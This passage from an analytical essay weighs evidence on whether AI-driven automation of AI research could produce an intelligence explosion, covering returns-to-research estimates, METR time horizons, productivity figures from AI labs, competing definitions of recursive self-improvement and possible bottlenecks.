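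Each requirement has its own r, and both must exceed one. For capability, Tadepalli uses the "time horizon" measured by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. This is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a model completes half the time. If research work is distributed across task lengths as METR's test tasks are, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the work that previously only people could do. This puts r for capability at 3.45, with a 95% interval from 0.60 to 8.22, which includes values below one.

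Efficiency returns are only 1.07. They equal the yearly growth of efficiency divided by that of research staff, which was about 2.4-fold. The central figure pools four estimates of efficiency growth, which imply very different results when used separately:

| What the estimate measures | Yearly improvement | Implied efficiency returns |
|---|---|---|
| Computing needed to answer science questions at a fixed score | 3.2-fold | 1.36 |
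| Computing needed to train language models | 2.7-fold | 1.15 |
| Computing needed to train image classifiers | 2.5-fold | 1.07 |
| Language-model gains that do not depend on scale | 1.09-fold | 0.10 |

The last row comes from retraining older designs with and without particular innovations. All but a factor of 2.6 of the nearly 7,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023 came from changes that help more as models get larger. If this is right, much of what researchers have counted as software progress depended on buying more chips, and such progress would slow sharply with the fixed stock of chips that these forecasts assume.

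The figure of 1.07 could also be too high because Tadepalli divides by the growth of staff alone, although the same companies were rapidly increasing their computing power for experiments. Using Ho and Whitfill's combined measure of inputs would lower the figure to about 0.8.

In 200,000 simulations that vary all the inputs, both conditions for an explosion hold in 49% of cases. Only the efficiency condition fails in 37%, only the capability condition fails in 7%, and both fail in the remaining 7%. Tadepalli warns against reading 49% as the probability of an explosion. That seems wise, because the model leaves out experimental computing. The more useful finding is that uncertainty about efficiency progress accounts for 45% of the uncertainty in the outcome, more than all the other inputs together.

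### A century in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that AI could produce a century of technological progress in ten years. Their forecast would still hold with r well below one, and they accept that ideas get harder to find. Following Bloom and colleagues' estimates for the American economy, they set λ at 0.75 and 1 − φ at 2.4, which gives an r of 0.31.

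They define a century of progress as the technological progress that would occur in a hundred years if the number of researchers grew by 4% a year. Technology would then improve by 0.75 × 4%/2.4, or 1.25% a year. To fit this progress into a decade, technology must improve by 12.5% a year. Because some work is duplicated, making progress ten times faster takes 10^(1/0.75), or 21.5 times as much research effort. Because ideas get harder to find, effort must then grow by 40% a year, a further 29-fold over the decade. The total increase is 21.5 × 29, or about 620-fold. If effort grows steadily instead of jumping at the start, it has to roughly double every year.

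Research productivity would fall about 62-fold during that decade, more than it fell in the United States between the 1930s and the 2000s.

The forecast depends almost entirely on whether research effort can grow that much. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative scenario, AI first matches total human research effort. Each year after that, AI efficiency rises 2.5-fold and the computing power available to run AI doubles, so effort grows fivefold a year, or about ten-millionfold in a decade. They calculate that this would bring more than three hundred years of progress. Growth at less than half that pace would still bring a century of progress.

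Such a calculation leaves a large margin for error, which helps the argument. But it assumes that better-trained AI and more copies of it are interchangeable, the assumption Tadepalli objects to. It also starts from the point at which AI can do almost all the cognitive work of research. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that clinical trials, laboratory equipment and sequential experiments would slow things down, and that mathematics would speed up more than particle physics. They doubt that these delays would prevent a century of progress in ten years, but nobody has measured how far thinking can replace experiments across science as a whole.

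### More chips or better software

Recent AI progress combines growth in computing power with improvements in software. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the computing power used to train leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, and software improvements have roughly tripled what each unit of computing power can achieve each year. With a fixed stock of chips, only the software improvements would continue.

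The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, allows a rough estimate of how much each trend contributes. Training with ten times the computing power adds about 15 points, and Cunningham and colleagues assume that a tenfold gain in software efficiency adds the same. On that basis, more computing power should add about 10 points a year and better software about 7.

If both trends continue at constant rates, the index rises in a straight line. The index has risen almost linearly with the logarithm of computing power across many orders of magnitude, so a tenfold increase in computing power still adds about as many points as before. The index would rise faster if developers bought chips at a faster rate, but that would not be evidence of a software explosion.

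METR's time horizons have sped up. By METR's figures, which Tadepalli uses, they doubled every 196 days between 2019 and 2025 but every 131 days from 2023 onwards. Chan and colleagues estimate that the doubling time has been about three months since 2024, down from seven months before. A single exponential therefore no longer fits the record well, but two exponentials joined at a break might. Two joined exponentials also fitted the history of computing costs about as well as a curve that keeps accelerating. Ho and Whitfill suggest that the break may have been the arrival of "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

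Much of the growth in time horizons also came from more computing power. One estimate attributes 46% of the growth to software. If that share applies to the recent period, software alone would double the time horizon about every nine months instead of every four. As with chess ratings, progress can look steady on one scale and accelerating on another. The same improvement in reliability could raise a model's time horizon from one hour to two hours at first, and from one week to two weeks later.

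### What AI adds to AI research

A more direct test is to measure how much AI speeds up AI research. Cunningham and colleagues list several measurements. In a METR survey, technical workers estimated that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Anthropic's report on its model Claude Mythos Preview put the figure at roughly four times. The lines of code added per Anthropic engineer per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026.

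The last number is probably the weakest evidence about research, though it sounds the most impressive. If coding used to take half of an engineer's time and AI made coding eight times faster, the engineer would finish projects only about 1.8 times as fast. Some of the extra code may also be longer or less useful than the code people wrote before.

Chan and colleagues report other signs of rapid automation. AI systems' share of approved code at Anthropic rose from a few percent in January 2025 to more than 80% in May 2026. The share of research and development work that AI systems completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. But OpenAI's GPT-6 still failed some research debugging tasks that experienced people can solve in hours or days.

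These figures don't show whether the feedback is strong enough to sustain itself. To find out, Cunningham and colleagues ask how much each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raises the productivity of AI research. Software efficiency and research inputs have both been tripling each year, so they set r at one. A year of software progress, worth about 7 points, must then triple the productivity of AI research for the next year's progress to be as fast, which requires a gain of about 15% per point. From reports by engineers, they estimate that the actual gain has been about 9% per point since coding agents arrived, so a year of progress would make research only about 1.9 times as productive.

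On this estimate, AI is speeding up its own development, but the effect would fade if developers stopped adding people and chips. Cunningham and colleagues say the return has been increasing recently and do not rule out that it will soon cross the threshold.

The threshold is very uncertain. Anson Ho estimated in 2026 that software efficiency, counting every stage of training, improves tenfold a year instead of threefold. If research inputs still tripled each year, r would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7% per point, which AI would already have crossed. But research inputs may also have grown faster lately, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. Comparing 9% with 15% therefore gives only weak evidence that the explosion has not begun.

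### Has the singularity begun?

People disagree about the present partly because they mean different things by "recursive self-improvement", the usual name for AI improving AI. METR (2026) classifies recent uses of the term. Elon Musk, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel apply it to any feedback loop in which AI helps improve AI. The researcher Nathan Lambert reserves it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic reserve it for a process that runs without people.

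| Meaning | What one would measure | State of the evidence in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any feedback | Whether AI contributes to AI research | Clearly true |
| Faster than exponential growth | Growth rate of capability or efficiency | Time horizons have sped up, but partly through more computing power |
| Self-sustaining acceleration | Growth with people and chips held fixed | Probably not yet, with large uncertainty |
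| Full autonomy | Share of development done without people | Not yet |

AI research began to automate itself at least ten years ago, on the loosest definition. Ord mentions a 2016 project in which AI found better methods for training neural networks, and a 2022 project in which it found a faster way to multiply matrices. Such feedback is common in technology. Engineers, for example, have long used computers to design computer chips.

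Clark's published position is more cautious than talk of a singularity suggests. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), Clark and Favaro rely on internal evidence that AI is doing a growing share of development, but they write of fully autonomous self-improvement, "We are not there yet". Chan and colleagues, who include Clark and Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, say productivity gains from automation have not yet reached the threshold for an intelligence explosion but are probably approaching it.

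Sam Altman's claim that the singularity has arrived is harder to assess because the ABC News headline about it doesn't include a measurable quantity that has supposedly changed. If Altman means that AI now helps build its successors, he is correct. If he means that progress would keep accelerating without more chips or people, the best available estimates suggest he is wrong, but they don't settle the question. If he means that human affairs have changed beyond recognition, the economic statistics described earlier show no such change.

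### The case for a longer wait

Erdil is among those who expect full automation and an explosion to take longer. One reason for doubt is that he and his colleagues, studying chess programs, found diminishing returns slightly too strong for software progress to sustain itself. Whitfill and Wu describe that study's evidence, which covers several fields, as imperfect and mixed. Another reason is that experiments require computing power. If experiments and insight are complements, an acceleration lasts only until experiments become scarce, and cleverer researchers cannot extend it for long.

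An acceleration could also stop once AI exhausts one kind of improvement. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a program that already uses a chip at 50% efficiency, which can become at most twice as efficient. Similarly, if a model's development consists of two processes that each take half the computing power, and AI can improve only one, overall efficiency can at most double, even if that process comes to need no computing power. They call such episodes growth spurts, and expect them first where AI can check its own work with few resources.

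Data could be another constraint. Chan and colleagues say the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even the current pace of progress after 2028. AI systems can generate their own training data in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, but biology may still require slow and expensive experiments. An explosion confined to software and mathematics might have little effect on most of the economy.

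These are good reasons to doubt dates based on extending a curve. Chan and colleagues extrapolate METR's recent trend to AI that can complete months-long research projects by mid-2028, but an AI that completes such projects in a test might not be able to do all the work of a laboratory. However, according to METR's note, the evidence for each possible bottleneck is not overwhelming, and nobody can rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

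If the software loop is too weak to accelerate progress by itself, adding the slower hardware loops could still do so. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill put the chance that automated software research would accelerate on its own at about 50%. Adding automated chip design raises it to about 75%, and also adding automated chip production raises it to about 90%. These figures leave out regulation, conflict and other human obstacles. The increase makes sense because past chip research yielded roughly five doublings of performance per dollar for each doubling of effort, and because factories that build factories directly relieve the shortage of computing power.

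Extra income could also pay for more chips and research. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines this economic feedback loop with the technological ones. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and 5% of the work in other sectors produces a singularity within six years. The six years start only once software research is fully automated, and the simulation doesn't predict when that will happen.
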